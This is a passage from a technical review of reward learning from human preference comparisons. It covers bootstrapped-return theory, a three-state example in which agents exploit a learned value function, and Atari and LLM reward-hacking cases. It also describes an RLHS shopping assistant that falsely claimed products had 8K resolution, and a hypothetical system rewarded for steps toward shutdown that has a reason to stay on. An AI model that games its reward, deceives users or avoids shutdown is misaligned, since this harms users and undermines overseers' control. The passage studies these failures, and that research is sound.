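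Without discounting, the total reward from an endless future can be infinite, so Marklund and Van Roy subtract the long-run average reward the rater expects from the reward at each step. V is then the expected sum of these differences over later steps. The corridor and room example shows how the separation works. An optimist expects the agent to end up in the room and stay there, for an average reward of 1 per step. A pessimist expects it to end up waiting in the corridor, for an average of 0. The optimist values the corridor at −2 relative to the room, and the pessimist values both at 0.

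| One-step segment | Ends in | Optimist's score | Pessimist's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait in the corridor | corridor | −1 − 2 = −3 | 0 + 0 = 0 |
| Go through the door | room | −2 + 0 = −2 | −1 + 0 = −1 |
| Stay in the room | room | 0 + 0 = 0 | 1 + 0 = 1 |
| Leave the room | corridor | −1 − 2 = −3 | 0 + 0 = 0 |

(Each sum is the reward relative to the expected average, plus the final value.)

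The optimist prefers going through the door to waiting 73% of the time, and the pessimist only 27% of the time. But they agree about any two segments that end in the same place, because their forecasts affect only comparisons between segments with different endings. Both score going through the door 2 points below staying in the room, and both score waiting the same as leaving.

### Why the reward comes out free of beliefs

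Marklund and Van Roy prove that this works in general if the rater satisfies two axioms. The axioms concern lotteries over endless futures, which no one could show to a rater, and her choices between segments, which a developer can observe.

The first axiom is that some reward function describes what she wants. Given any two lotteries, she prefers the one with the higher long-run average reward. If the averages are equal, she prefers the one with the higher expected total reward relative to that average.

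The second axiom is that she imagines the future consistently. She imagines every segment continuing under the same policy and transition law, both of which may be wrong. She prefers one segment to another exactly when she would prefer the lottery that starts with the first and continues this way to the lottery that starts with the second and continues this way. The axiom also requires that, in this imagined future, the long-run share of time the agent spends in each state does not depend on where it starts.

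They prove in their Alignment Theorem that some pair of reward and value functions fits all of the rater's choices between segments when each segment is scored by its bootstrapped return. They also prove that in every such pair, the reward function ranks lotteries over futures exactly as the rater does.

1. Her score for a segment is the total she expects from it and the imagined future together. Relative to the average reward, this is the sum of the segment's relative rewards plus V(end), so at least one pair of functions fits.
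2. Suppose a second pair also fits. Among segments that end in one fixed state, V(end) is the same for all of them and cancels. The two reward functions must therefore rank these segments identically, and so must put single steps in the same order.
3. They must also agree about relative sizes. If one function placed a step closer to the best step than the other did, the analyst could repeat that step many times and compare it with a long mixture of the best and worst steps. For some mixture, the two functions would disagree about which segment was better, which is impossible if both fit.
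4. The two reward functions can therefore differ only by a positive scale and a constant. Neither changes the ranking of endless futures.

Long segments thus serve the same purpose as the lotteries in Skalse and colleagues' analysis. Suppose going through the door reduces the total reward by an unknown amount c. The analyst can compare going in, staying k steps and leaving again with waiting in the corridor for the same k + 2 steps. Both segments end in the corridor, and their totals differ by k − c, so the rater switches to the first one when k exceeds c. Her choices need not follow the logistic formula, as long as she chooses her preferred segment more than half the time. But the proof lets her compare any sequences of states and actions, including ones that are impossible in the environment. If an environment doesn't allow steps to repeat and combine like this, a rater who makes no mistakes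 may reveal little more than the order of the rewards.

The rater's beliefs affect only the constant. The optimist expects a higher average reward, so her relative rewards are all 1 lower than the pessimist's. This makes no difference in a task that never ends, but it would matter for the robot that can leave the building early. Adding comparisons between segments of different lengths would not solve the problem, because each rater subtracts her own expected average from every extra step.

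### Two simulated raters on a grid

To see how much data the method needs, Marklund and Van Roy simulated two raters who wanted a robot to reach the top right corner of a 5-by-5 grid and stay there. The reward was 1 in that corner and 0 elsewhere. Both raters believed that the robot had a 90% chance of moving towards the goal at each step and would otherwise stay put. The second rater also believed that the grid wraps around.

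The bottom left corner is eight moves from the goal, which takes 8.9 steps on average at this rate. The first rater forecast this correctly and so valued the corner 8.9 points below the goal. The second thought the goal was only two moves away and valued the corner 2.2 points below the goal.

Each segment consisted of three neighbouring states that the robot visited by moving at random. The simulated raters compared pairs of segments using the logistic formula, and a program fitted 50 numbers, one reward and one value for each cell. Marklund and Van Roy made the task harder by leaving out pairs that ended in the same cell. They then rescaled the learned rewards to run from 0 to 1 and measured the root-mean-square error. The error fell to 0.1 after roughly 15,000 comparisons, and the program recovered the same reward from both raters.

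That is about 300 comparisons for each number, on a grid of 25 cells. In a second experiment, Marklund and Van Roy multiplied the first rater's values by 2, 4 and 8, and learning slowed considerably, probably because large differences in value make differences in reward hard to detect. If one segment's final value is 8 points higher, the rater chooses it 99.97% of the time. If the other segment's reward is 1 point higher, that falls only to 99.91%, and detecting such a small change takes a great many answers.

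Learning was faster when all segments ended in the same cell, especially when the values were large. A developer could therefore choose pairs that end in the same state, though in a rich environment two segments rarely end in exactly the same one.

### When the analyst assumes the wrong rule

In practice the analyst doesn't know which rule a rater follows. For each combination of true and assumed rule, Marklund and Van Roy worked out whether a reward fitted to unlimited data is guaranteed to rank futures as the rater does. The table shows their results.

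| Rater's actual rule | Analyst assumes partial return | Analyst assumes regret | Analyst assumes bootstrapped return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | Yes | No | Yes |
| Regret, correct beliefs | Yes, under the true transition law | Yes, under the true transition law | Yes, under the true transition law |
| Regret, incorrect beliefs | No | No | No |
| Bootstrapped return, any beliefs | No | No | Yes |

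(In the two regret rows, the analyst knows the true transition law.)

If a rater judges by partial return, it is safe to assume bootstrapped return, because partial return is the special case in which V is zero everywhere. Assuming regret for such a rater is not safe. For example, suppose that in a good state, staying has a reward slightly below zero and leaving has a reward of zero, while in a bad state every action has a reward of -1. The agent should stay in the good state. But no table of advantages can represent the bad state's rewards, because at least one action in every state must have an advantage of zero. The best-fitting table ranks leaving the good state above staying, so an agent that follows it leaves.

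For a regret rater, the partial-return and bootstrapped models both output her advantages as the reward, and the bootstrapped model also outputs a value of zero everywhere. If her beliefs are correct, these advantages lead to the right policy in the original environment. If she wrongly thinks that the grid wraps around, moving left from the left edge gets a high score, and the robot keeps bumping into the wall. None of the three models can correct this, because the score of every step already includes her forecasts.

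If an analyst assumes that a rater compares segments by partial return when she actually uses bootstrapped return, the inferred reward depends on which pairs she sees. Suppose two actions in the same state have rewards of 0 and 0.5. In one pair, the first action leads to a state she values at 1, and the second leads to a state she values at −1. The segments' scores are 1 and −0.5, so she prefers the first segment 82% of the time. If this pair appears often enough, the analyst will conclude that the first action has the higher reward, even if her values are accurate. Marklund and colleagues later proved that, with some data sets, this mistake yields her value function instead of her reward.

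Bootstrapped return has the best results in the table, but a good fit does not show that the rater uses it, because it also perfectly fits the answers of a rater who judges by regret.

### Pairs that start in the same state

The Alignment Theorem assumes that the rater compares segments with different starting states. To see why this matters, shape the reward with a potential Φ, using γ = 1, and subtract Φ from the value function. The shaping adds Φ(end) − Φ(start) to the sum of rewards, and the change in V subtracts Φ(end), so

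new score = old score − Φ(start).

If the two segments in every pair start in the same state, this change cancels, and the analyst cannot separate reward from value. The same is true for γ below 1 if the rater discounts the rewards and the final value.

In the corridor example, subtracting the optimist's values turns her relative rewards into −1 for waiting, 0 for going through the door, 0 for staying in the room and −3 for leaving it. A rater who had these rewards and ignored the future would answer every same-start question as the optimist does. Their answers can differ when the two options have different starting states. For example, the optimist would prefer staying in the room to going through the door 88% of the time, while the other rater would be indifferent.

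Random outcomes can help. If the door opens only sometimes, the rater can compare a push that succeeds with one that fails. Both segments start in the corridor with the same action, so her answer reveals how much more she values the room than the corridor, provided the reward for a push does not depend on its outcome. No such pairs exist when each action has only one possible result, as when a chatbot adds words to a prompt.

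A rater who takes the starting state into account causes a similar problem even when the starting states differ. Suppose she scores a segment by its rewards plus V(end) minus half of V(start). The bootstrapped model fits her answers perfectly, but with r + ½[V(s′) − V(s)] as the reward and ½V as the value function. For the optimist, the fitted reward for going through the door would be −1, the same as for waiting, although the true reward for going through the door is 1 point lower.

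In Knox and colleagues' delivery study, people gave the starting value about half the weight that regret requires. If people generally judge this way, fitting bootstrapped return yields a reward about halfway between the true reward and the advantage. That reward is still adequate for finding the best policy in the original environment, but it includes part of the rater's forecast.

Marklund and Van Roy suggest adding another free quantity to the model for the starting state, so that it also covers regret. But the data would then determine the reward only up to potential shaping, whichever pairs the rater saw, because adding Φ(start) to the new quantity would offset the change in the equation above.

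### Rational expectations

Econometricians usually assume, as Rust did for Zurcher, that the agent has rational expectations, meaning that its beliefs about the transition law are correct. Rawat and Rust call this a strong identifying assumption and point out that methods that learn directly from recorded transitions also rely on it implicitly, even though they don't specify a transition law.

Without this assumption, an agent's choices don't separate its goals from its beliefs. Suppose someone waits in the corridor because she wrongly thinks the door is locked. With γ = 0.9, reaching the room would bring her a discounted value of 9. An analyst who assumes she knows the door opens must conclude that she dislikes going through it by at least 9 points, when she actually dislikes it by 1. More records of her waiting would make the analyst more confident in this wrong conclusion.

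The scoring rules differ in how much they depend on the rater's beliefs. Under partial return, the rater makes no forecast, so the analyst doesn't have to assume rational expectations. Regret requires that assumption, because the analyst has to work out what the rater thinks the best action would have achieved. Bootstrapped return avoids it by fitting the forecast as a separate function. This is possible because, as Marklund and Van Roy note, segments show outcomes as well as actions and so give the rater some indication of whether her goals are being met, whereas a record of someone waiting in a corridor contains no such judgement.

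Assmus and colleagues assume a compromise rule, in which the rater adds discounted rewards to a forecast of the return from the segment's last state and action if the agent carries on with its current policy. The forecast can be wrong by up to a fixed amount in either direction. Assmus and colleagues never separate the forecast from the reward. They convert the share of raters who prefer a segment into a difference in scores and use that difference to adjust the policy directly, so any error in the forecast affects training. Longer segments reduce the error's weight. With γ = 0.9 and ten steps, an error counts for 0.9⁹, or 39%, of its size. But they also found that performance suffered when segments were too long.

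An analyst who already knows the rewards can use choices to learn about beliefs. Rawat and Rust describe a 2025 study by Anderson and colleagues of professional tennis players, who choose where to aim each serve. The analyst can reasonably assume that winning the game is worth 1 to the server and losing it 0, and can then infer from the choice of serve how the server thinks each direction affects the chance of winning. Anderson and colleagues attribute the players' suboptimal serving to distorted beliefs, which suggests that even highly practiced experts may not have rational expectations.

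Knowing the rewards is not enough to recover beliefs. In the bus model with 90 mileage bins, fully describing beliefs takes about 16,000 free probabilities, but Zurcher's choices provide only 90 numbers. Anderson and colleagues therefore also restrict the form that beliefs can take. The bootstrapped model avoids this problem because it never recovers the beliefs themselves. It shows how promising a rater finds each state, but not whether a low value reflects the rater's view of the environment or a low opinion of the agent.

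### How raters imagine the future

The condition on long-run shares of time rules out some ordinary beliefs. A rater who thinks a robot will be permanently damaged if it falls downstairs expects a different long-run average from the bottom of the stairs than from the top. The amount she subtracts from each step then varies between states instead of being constant, so the proof fails. The condition does allow a win and a loss that each give a reward once and then lead to the same final state.

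Taken literally, the second axiom even excludes some partial-return raters. Marklund and Van Roy give an example with two states, a good one with reward 1 and a bad one with reward −1. A rater who ignores the future prefers a segment that collects the 1 and ends in the bad state to a segment with no steps that stays in the good state. No consistent forecast justifies this preference, because the first segment is the second one followed by the worst possible move. Marklund and Van Roy solve this by adding an imaginary state with zero reward. The rater supposes the agent goes there when the segment ends. This technical fix doesn't affect how the analyst fits the data.

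In practice, raters may also learn from what they watch. Someone who thinks a grid wraps around may change her mind after seeing the robot bump into a wall. The value she assigns to a final state would then depend on which segment led there, so it would no longer cancel when two segments end in the same state. Marklund and Van Roy suggest modelling a rater who is uncertain about the transition law and updates her beliefs, but they leave this for later work.

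Marklund and Van Roy also assume that the reward depends on states the rater can observe. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) considers raters who misjudge what has already happened, such as one who believes a robot has grasped a ball when it hasn't. It represents the rater's belief as a list of features, each with a strength, and shows that the ambiguity about her goals disappears if her beliefs across all observations cover the feature combinations that can occur in the environment. This requires a model of how observations lead to beliefs. Marklund and Van Roy's method does not need such a model for beliefs about the future.

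The grid experiment cannot address these concerns, because its simulated raters followed exactly the rule that the program assumed. The evidence from people is indirect. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) reports that priming people with different beliefs about the agent's capability significantly changed their preferences. This contradicts both pure partial return and a version of regret in which raters always assume perfect play. But the paper's model sums the advantages under the policy that the rater expects, so the study does not test bootstrapped return.

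They also take a different view of how to handle wrong beliefs. In one of their examples, a car can take a short road along a cliff or a longer one inland. A rater who expects perfect driving prefers the cliff road, and a car that learns from her answers but drives imperfectly may go over the edge. Dandekar and colleagues therefore want raters to have accurate beliefs about what the trained agent will be able to do. In their simulations, raters who assumed the agent would act perfectly were often making a mistake. Marklund and Van Roy would instead treat the rater's optimism as part of V, discard V, and let the agent plan with the reward and its own model of the road. This is attractive if the agent has an accurate model of its own limits and the data are good enough to separate r from V. If either condition fails, correcting the raters' beliefs may be safer.

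Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues came closest to testing the model when they considered a rule that scores a segment by its change in expected return. That rule also includes the value of the starting state and assumes that the rater knows the transition law and the best policy. They describe it as closely related to bootstrapped return, which they leave to future work. A direct test could give two groups of people the same list of rewards but different road maps, then check whether the fitted rewards agree. Marklund and colleagues have since cautioned that perfectly separating ends from means may be too difficult.

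## When a learned reward is really a value function: a three-state example

If a rater looks ahead but the analyst assumes she doesn't, the fitted reward can actually be her value function. Marklund and colleagues built a three-state example in which an agent trained on such a reward performs as badly as possible, even though the rater's forecasts are correct.

### A long wait, a small cost and a large reward

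The agent spends most of its time in a common state, where the reward is 0. It can wait there or try to move on, and each attempt succeeds with probability ε. Success takes it to an intermediate state with a reward of −1, where it can stay or move on to the final state. The final state has a large reward, M, and the agent always returns from there to the common state. The rater wants the highest possible average reward per step.

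With ε = 1/15 and M = 20, an agent that always tries to move on spends an average of 15 steps in the common state, one in the intermediate state and one in the final state. It earns 0 − 1 + 20 = 19 in 17 steps, or about 1.12 per step. Waiting forever in the common state earns 0 per step, while staying forever in the intermediate state earns −1, the worst possible average.

The intermediate state is still valuable because reaching it saves 15 steps of waiting. Each step is worth 19/17 on average, so the state's value is 15 × 19/17 = 16.76 higher than the common state's. The final state is worth another 2.12, because the agent has already incurred the penalty of 1 and used a step worth 1.12. If the common state has a value of 0, the three values are 0, 16.76 and 18.88.

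### How the learner recovers V

Suppose the rater compares pairs of one-step segments that start in the same state, and scores them by bootstrapped return, the forecast-based rule of Marklund and Van Roy. Her score for a segment is r(s₀) + V(s₁), where s₀ is the starting state and s₁ the state the agent reaches. The learner assumes that she simply adds up the rewards of the two states, r̂(s₀) + r̂(s₁). Both segments have the same s₀, so the first term cancels on each side. With unlimited answers, the log odds then give

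r̂(s₁) − r̂(s₁′) = V(s₁) − V(s₁′),

where s₁′ is the state that the other segment reaches. If a chain of such comparisons links all the states, r̂ equals V plus a single constant. The example has the necessary links. An attempt to leave the common state may fail or succeed, which links the common and intermediate states, and the two actions in the intermediate state link it to the final state.

An agent that maximizes this learned reward goes to the intermediate state and stays there. It collects a learned reward of 16.76 per step, while following the correct cycle would average (16.76 + 18.88)/17 = 2.10. The agent's true reward averages −1 per step. Marklund and colleagues prove that this happens for every ε between 0 and 1 if M is large enough, and with ε = 1/15 any M above 1.08 is sufficient.

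The result doesn't require an accurate estimate of V. A rater with these values would prefer failing to leave the common state only about once in 19 million comparisons, so no real data set would be large enough to estimate the gap of 16.76 accurately. But if the learner estimates the smaller gap of 2.12 correctly, the agent will stop in the intermediate state as long as the learned gap between that state and the common state exceeds 0.14. A rater who preferred reaching the intermediate state just 54% of the time would imply a gap above that threshold.

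### Why a little mixing is enough

With longer segments, the learner recovers a blend of reward and value instead of V itself. Marklund and colleagues therefore consider learned rewards that, apart from scale and an added constant, equal

(1 − β) r + β V, with β between 0 and 1.

The next table shows the average reward per step for three policies, with ε = 1/15 and M = 20 as before.

| Policy | True reward | 10% value | 15% value | Value only |
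|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait in the common state | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Keep cycling | 1.12 | 1.22 | 1.26 | 2.10 |
| Stop in the intermediate state | −1 | 0.78 | 1.66 | 16.76 |

The agent still behaves correctly when the share of value is 10%, but at 15% it stops in the intermediate state. The switch comes at about 12.6%, or at 1.2% if the final reward is ten times as large and the wait ten times as long. Marklund and colleagues prove that for any fixed share of value, however small, the agent will stop in the intermediate state if M is large enough and ε small enough.

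This happens because the intermediate state's value is nearly M, and the learned reward includes a fraction β of it on every step. The agent can collect M itself only about once every 1/ε steps. Stopping therefore yields roughly βM − 1 per step, while cycling yields roughly εM, so stopping is better once β exceeds about ε + 1/M.

Marklund and colleagues trace the failure to two properties of the environment:

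- Some states have a high reward, but the agent cannot visit them often.
- Some states have a high value and the agent can visit them often, but their reward is well below average.

The result depends on both the chance that an attempt to leave the common state fails and the agent's ability to stay in the intermediate state. If every attempt succeeded, the agent could reach the final state every third step. Even with V as its reward, it would then earn 6.67 per step by cycling and 6.33 by staying in the intermediate state, so it would cycle. If it couldn't stay in the intermediate state, it couldn't collect the misplaced reward repeatedly.

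Potential shaping also uses V, but it is safe because it adds the value of the state the agent enters and subtracts the value of the state it leaves. In an undiscounted task, a step that ends where it began therefore brings no gain from shaping. A learner that mistakes V for the reward gives the agent V at every step it spends in a state and subtracts nothing when it leaves.

### A constant for each state

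Marklund and colleagues assume that reward depends only on the state, so their learner has only one free constant. If reward can also depend on the action, as in the corridor and room example, the same kind of data leave one free constant per state. Comparisons of one-step segments that start in the same state show that moving is 0.8 better than staying in the corridor (state 1) and 2.8 worse in the room (state 2). These are differences in Q, and adding the same number to both of a state's Q-values leaves them unchanged.

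| State | Action | Q | Q with 5 added in state 1 | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | stay | 7.2 | 12.2 | −0.8 |
| 1 | move | 8 | 13 | 0 |
| 2 | stay | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 2 | move | 7.2 | 7.2 | −2.8 |

All three columns fit every within-state comparison equally well, and an agent that takes the action with the highest entry in its current state chooses correctly with any of them. But suppose a developer treats the middle column as a reward and trains an agent with γ = 0.9. Staying in the corridor forever is worth 12.2/(1 − 0.9) = 122. Going through the door and staying in the room is worth 13 + 0.9 × 100 = 103, and going through and coming straight back is worth 118.3. From the room, leaving for the corridor is worth 7.2 + 0.9 × 122 = 117, compared with 100 for staying. So the agent stays in the corridor and leaves the room, which is the reverse of the best policy. Its true return from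 the corridor is 0 instead of 8.

The unaltered Q gives the right policy here, and so does adding any constant between 0 and about 2.9 to its state 1 values. Above about 3.1 the policy reverses completely. Within-state data cannot distinguish between these constants, so the result depends on details of the fitting procedure, such as the network's starting weights or a penalty on large outputs. An econometrician who sets an anchor action's reward to zero has at least written the assumption down. The constant set by the fitting procedure is equally consequential, but the developer may never know about it.

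The highest entry in each state is V(s) plus the unknown constant. Subtracting it from both of the state's entries removes the problem, because the constant cancels and only the advantage is left. Knox and colleagues showed that using the advantage as a reward preserves the best policy, though errors in a learned advantage can change which policy is best.

Comparisons across states would determine the constants, but they would not make Q a safe reward. In the three-state example, Q gives a reward of 14.65 for each step the agent stays in the intermediate state, far more than the 2.10 per step from cycling. *Rewarding Progress* (2024) similarly recommends using advantages to score the steps of a language model's reasoning, because Q mixes the quality of a step with the value of the position it started from.

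### The agent on the ladder

Marklund and colleagues cite Atari experiments as evidence from trained agents. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) trained agents on nine games using expert demonstrations and comparisons of 1.7-second clips, with the partial-return rule. They normally kept collecting comparisons as the agent learned, but in one test they froze the reward model from a successful run and trained a new agent on it from scratch. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agents found ways to raise the predicted reward while their game scores collapsed.

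In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent has to use a ladder to reach the key it needs to complete the level. The agent trained on the frozen model climbed to the top rung and stayed there. Marklund and colleagues note that in the video of this agent, the learned reward is high while the agent climbs, which suggests that the model rewards approaching the key. The game also has both of their properties, since the agent can complete the level only once but can stand on the ladder indefinitely. In Private Eye, the agent paced back and forth under a window where a suspect was hiding.

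This looks much like the three-state example, but a rater's forecasts probably did not cause it. In most of the experiments the "rater" was a program that compared the game scores earned within each clip, so it made no forecasts. The program evidently supplied the answers here, because the frozen models came from the best of several runs and the experiments with people had only one run each. Ibarz and colleagues blame imprecise timing. The learned rewards matched the true ones less closely over 25 steps than over 1,000, and an agent could exploit the difference. A clip in which the agent scores also includes the moments leading up to the score, and comparing totals doesn't show which moment earned the points. The ladder is good evidence of what an agent does when a model rewards the approach to a goal, but it is weak evidence of how the model came to reward that approach.

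The experiments with human raters are more relevant to the second point. The instructions told raters to judge only the outcomes they could see, yet they preferred clips where the agent seemed to be exploring in particular directions. This created what Ibarz and colleagues call "reward pits", which trapped the agent in repetitive and fruitless behaviour. In Pong and Breakout, raters prioritised hitting the ball over scoring points, and the agent sometimes dropped the ball to get an easy hit after the restart. Hitting the ball is a means to scoring, so this is probably the study's clearest case of human answers turning a means into an end. In Beamrider, though, human answers worked better than the program's, probably because the raters were implicitly shaping the reward.

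Other faults in the same study have different causes. In Private Eye, the agent sometimes jumped at the suspect and missed. Marklund and colleagues count this as a separate fault, in which the model rewards almost catching him. In Montezuma's Revenge, human raters penalized deaths, which the game does not, and the agent became passive. Random mistakes in 5–10% of the human answers also hurt performance in that game. In Seaquest, agents never learned to resurface, largely because the experimenters had replaced the ends of episodes with a small penalty, which was outweighed by the benefit of more time to shoot enemies.

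A later case, from *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, is also ambiguous. An agent in a grid world was supposed to water every tomato, but the learned reward function gave reward for entering any square with a tomato, watered or not, so the agent stayed on one square. The paper cites Marklund and colleagues and interprets this as confusing means with ends. But the preferences were over whole trajectories, which leave no later outcomes to forecast, so the reward model may have failed to distinguish watering a tomato from being on its square.

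### Hypothetical cases and deployed systems

Marklund and colleagues add two explicitly hypothetical examples. In one, a company trains an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder on choices between transcripts of professional therapy. Treatment often begins by asking a patient to resist a compulsion for a minute or so, then for longer. If the learned reward is positive for these short abstentions, and a cured patient stops coming, the AI therapist may get the most reward by repeating the first exercise forever. In the other, people want an AI system to shut down, and the learned reward is positive for steps towards shutting down. The system then has a reason to stay on and keep taking such steps. This differs from the usual argument that a system will avoid shutdown because it needs to be running to achieve its other goals.

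No one has observed either case, and the theorems don't show that any deployed system has learned a value function as its reward. The theorem about slight mixing applies only to the three-state example. Marklund and colleagues think their definition of mixing is probably too strict for real learned rewards, which are unlikely to be an exact blend of r and V, and they leave a general theorem and tests in real environments to later work. The analysis also assumes that the learned reward stays fixed while the agent optimizes it fully. Ibarz and colleagues saw persistent exploitation only with frozen reward models, because otherwise raters could use fresh comparisons to mark down a new exploit once the agent began to use it.

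The closest parallel in language models comes from mathematics problems. In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained a model to score each step of a solution. They labelled a step correct if at least one of eight attempts to continue from it reached the right answer, so the score is a kind of forecast. They used the sum of these scores as a reward, alongside a reward for a correct final answer. The language model learned to write long strings of pointless steps, some just a word or an emoji. A 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy on a standard test fell from 24.9% before training to 11.2% after the first round, compared with 30.6% when only correct answers earned reward.

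When Gao and colleagues instead rewarded each step with its own score minus the next step's, accuracy was 30.7%. The intermediate scores cancel when the rewards are summed, as in potential shaping, so extra steps can't add to the total. But these differences have the opposite sign from those in ordinary shaping, and the proof that shaping preserves the best policy doesn't cover them.

Step rewards can teach a model the wrong behaviour even when they are not forecasts of success. *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) used human labels of whether each step was correct, and adding up the scores still taught a model to write out its thinking without solving the problem. Scoring a solution by its worst step largely prevented this. *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses a different fault, that the absolute level of step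 scores can reward fluent solutions with wrong answers. It re-centres the scores of those solutions and concludes that step scores work best as relative signals.

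## Reward models trained on pairs of chatbot responses

To fine-tune a chatbot on human preferences, developers show a rater one prompt and two complete responses, and she picks the better one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from PRISM, a data set with feedback from 1,500 people in 75 countries on 21 language models. The prompt is a question about who the South African president is. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and suggested checking a recent source, and the rater preferred the second answer.

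The reward model is usually a language model with its final layer replaced so that it outputs a single score r(x,y) for response y to prompt x. Developers fit these scores to the raters' choices using the Bradley–Terry formula. They then train the chatbot to produce high-scoring responses, with a penalty for moving too far from a reference model, normally the chatbot before this training.

### When the response ends the episode

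The prompt x is the starting state, and the whole response y is one action. If nothing that matters happens after the response, its partial return is its score, r(x,y). Its bootstrapped return is also r(x,y), because the value of the final state is zero. Its regret is V(x) − r(x,y), where V(x) is the score of the best possible response. V(x) cancels when comparing two responses to the same prompt.

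If two responses score 3 and 2 and the best possible one would score 5, their regrets are 2 and 3. Under all three rules, the rater prefers the first response 73% of the time. She doesn't need to know what an ideal response would look like, because any mistake about V(x) cancels out. The analyst's choice of rule therefore makes no difference at the level of the whole response.

A chatbot writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, but a comparison of complete responses constrains only the sum of the tokens' rewards. As with clips that share a start and an end, undiscounted potential shaping can move reward from one token to another without changing any comparison, provided the potential is the same for all finished responses. Comparisons therefore can't show whether the score came from the first sentence or the last, however many are collected.

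Developers usually avoid the question by giving zero reward until the last token and then the whole score, as Knox and colleagues describe for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. This is safe as long as training doesn't discount from token to token. With γ = 0.99 per token, the chatbot would learn to give a 20-token response with a score of 1 instead of a 100-token response with a score of 2, because the shorter one would be worth 0.83 at the start and the longer one 0.74.

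### Conversations that continue

Suppose a user describes a problem vaguely. The chatbot can guess at a solution, which gives a reward of 1 now and makes the rest of the conversation worth 0.5. It can also ask a clarifying question, which gives no reward now but makes the rest of the conversation worth 3. A partial-return rater prefers the guess 73% of the time. A rater who includes the rest of the conversation compares 1.5 with 3 and prefers the question 82% of the time. Regret and bootstrapped return give the same preference probabilities here if the rater forecasts the rest of the conversation correctly, because both responses follow the same message.

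Developers commonly treat each response as if it ended the episode. Liu and colleagues call this a contextual bandit, a one-step problem in which each prompt is independent of the others. Knox and colleagues point out that this amounts to setting γ to 0 during training, even for chatbots that hold long conversations, and they call the decision unexplained. If raters judged only the immediate reward, a chatbot trained this way would learn to guess.

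Knox and colleagues offer another interpretation. If raters judge by regret, they have already looked ahead and the fitted score is an advantage, so the chatbot only has to give the highest-scoring response at each turn. The code and the resulting chatbot stay the same, but γ = 0 is no longer a questionable assumption.

This would explain why one-step training works well in conversations, but chatbot data of this kind can't confirm it. The evidence that people judge by regret comes from a delivery game on a grid. Comparisons between responses to the same prompt also leave a constant undetermined for each prompt, as do other comparisons that start in the same state. That would matter to a developer who wanted the chatbot to plan several turns ahead.

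Another option is to compare longer stretches of dialogue. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes SDPO, a 2025 method that assigns credit to key segments of a conversation, on the grounds that single turns are too local and whole sessions too coarse. But if a segment ends mid-conversation, the analyst again has to ask whether raters considered what would come next.

### Consequences after the conversation

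A response can also affect the user after the conversation ends. Someone who asks for shopping advice gets most of the benefit or harm later, from the product she buys. The conversation's final state therefore has a value that the rater has to forecast, and the forecast depends partly on what the chatbot said.

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied this with a shopping assistant. The assistant could see the features of three products, while the customer had to ask about them. Each customer had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution. Her true utility was 0 if she bought nothing and −1 if she bought a product that failed the requirement. If the product met it, her utility was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price she paid.

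Liang and colleagues trained two versions of the language model Llama-3-8B on comparisons made by a larger language model playing the customer. The simulated customer judged the conversations immediately for one version, and for the other only after finding out whether the product met the requirement. They then tested both versions on 200 people in 10 scenarios.

| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on feedback after the outcome |
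|---|---|---|
| Rating right after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

(The regret rate reflects buyers' decisions to return the product. It is unrelated to the regret scoring rule.)

Right after the conversation, people rated the two assistants almost equally, so immediate judgements would barely have distinguished them. But people who used the first assistant did worse on average than if they had bought nothing. In one example, an assistant trained on immediate feedback falsely told the customer that two products had 8K resolution.

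Marklund and Van Roy dealt with mistaken forecasts by fitting the rater's forecast separately and discarding it. Here that would leave little to train on, because nearly all the reward comes after the conversation. Liang and colleagues instead extend what the rater sees to include the outcome. A language model can simulate that outcome without access to the conversation, so the assistant can't make the outcome look better by exaggerating, though the simulation may still be wrong.

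The experiment is a favourable case because the customer learns at once whether the product meets a clear requirement. The effects of medical or career advice may take years to appear and are much harder to simulate. Liang and colleagues accept that a simple simulation may not be enough for long chains of cause and effect.

### A free constant for each prompt

The comparisons leave one number undetermined for each prompt, just as Harold Zurcher's decisions did for each mileage, even if the response ends the episode and all raters agree. Adding any function of the prompt, c(x), to the scores shifts the scores of both responses equally, so the choice probabilities do not change.

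The constant has no effect on a chatbot trained with the usual penalty. For each prompt, the developers maximize the expected score minus τ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the chatbot's response probabilities π have moved from the reference model's. The solution is

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x,y)/τ) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the sum of the numerator over all responses. Adding c(x) to the scores multiplies both the numerator and Z(x) by exp(c(x)/τ), which cancels. The constant also cancels in best-of-N sampling, which generates several responses to a prompt and returns the one with the highest score.

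The constant chosen for each prompt matters when developers compare scores across prompts. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, illustrates this with a small model of engine replacement, in which mileage corresponds to the prompt. Rawat chooses the constants with a normalization that calculates rewards from the trained policy's own probabilities.

| Mileage | Action | True reward | Recovered reward |
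|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Keep | 1.0 | 0.24 |
| Low | Replace | −0.5 | −1.26 |
| High | Keep | 0.2 | 0.30 |
| High | Replace | −0.5 | −0.40 |

In both columns, keeping the engine is better than replacing it by 1.5 at low mileage and 0.7 at high mileage. But the recovered reward for keeping the engine is slightly higher at high mileage than at low mileage, whereas the true reward is only a fifth as large at high mileage.

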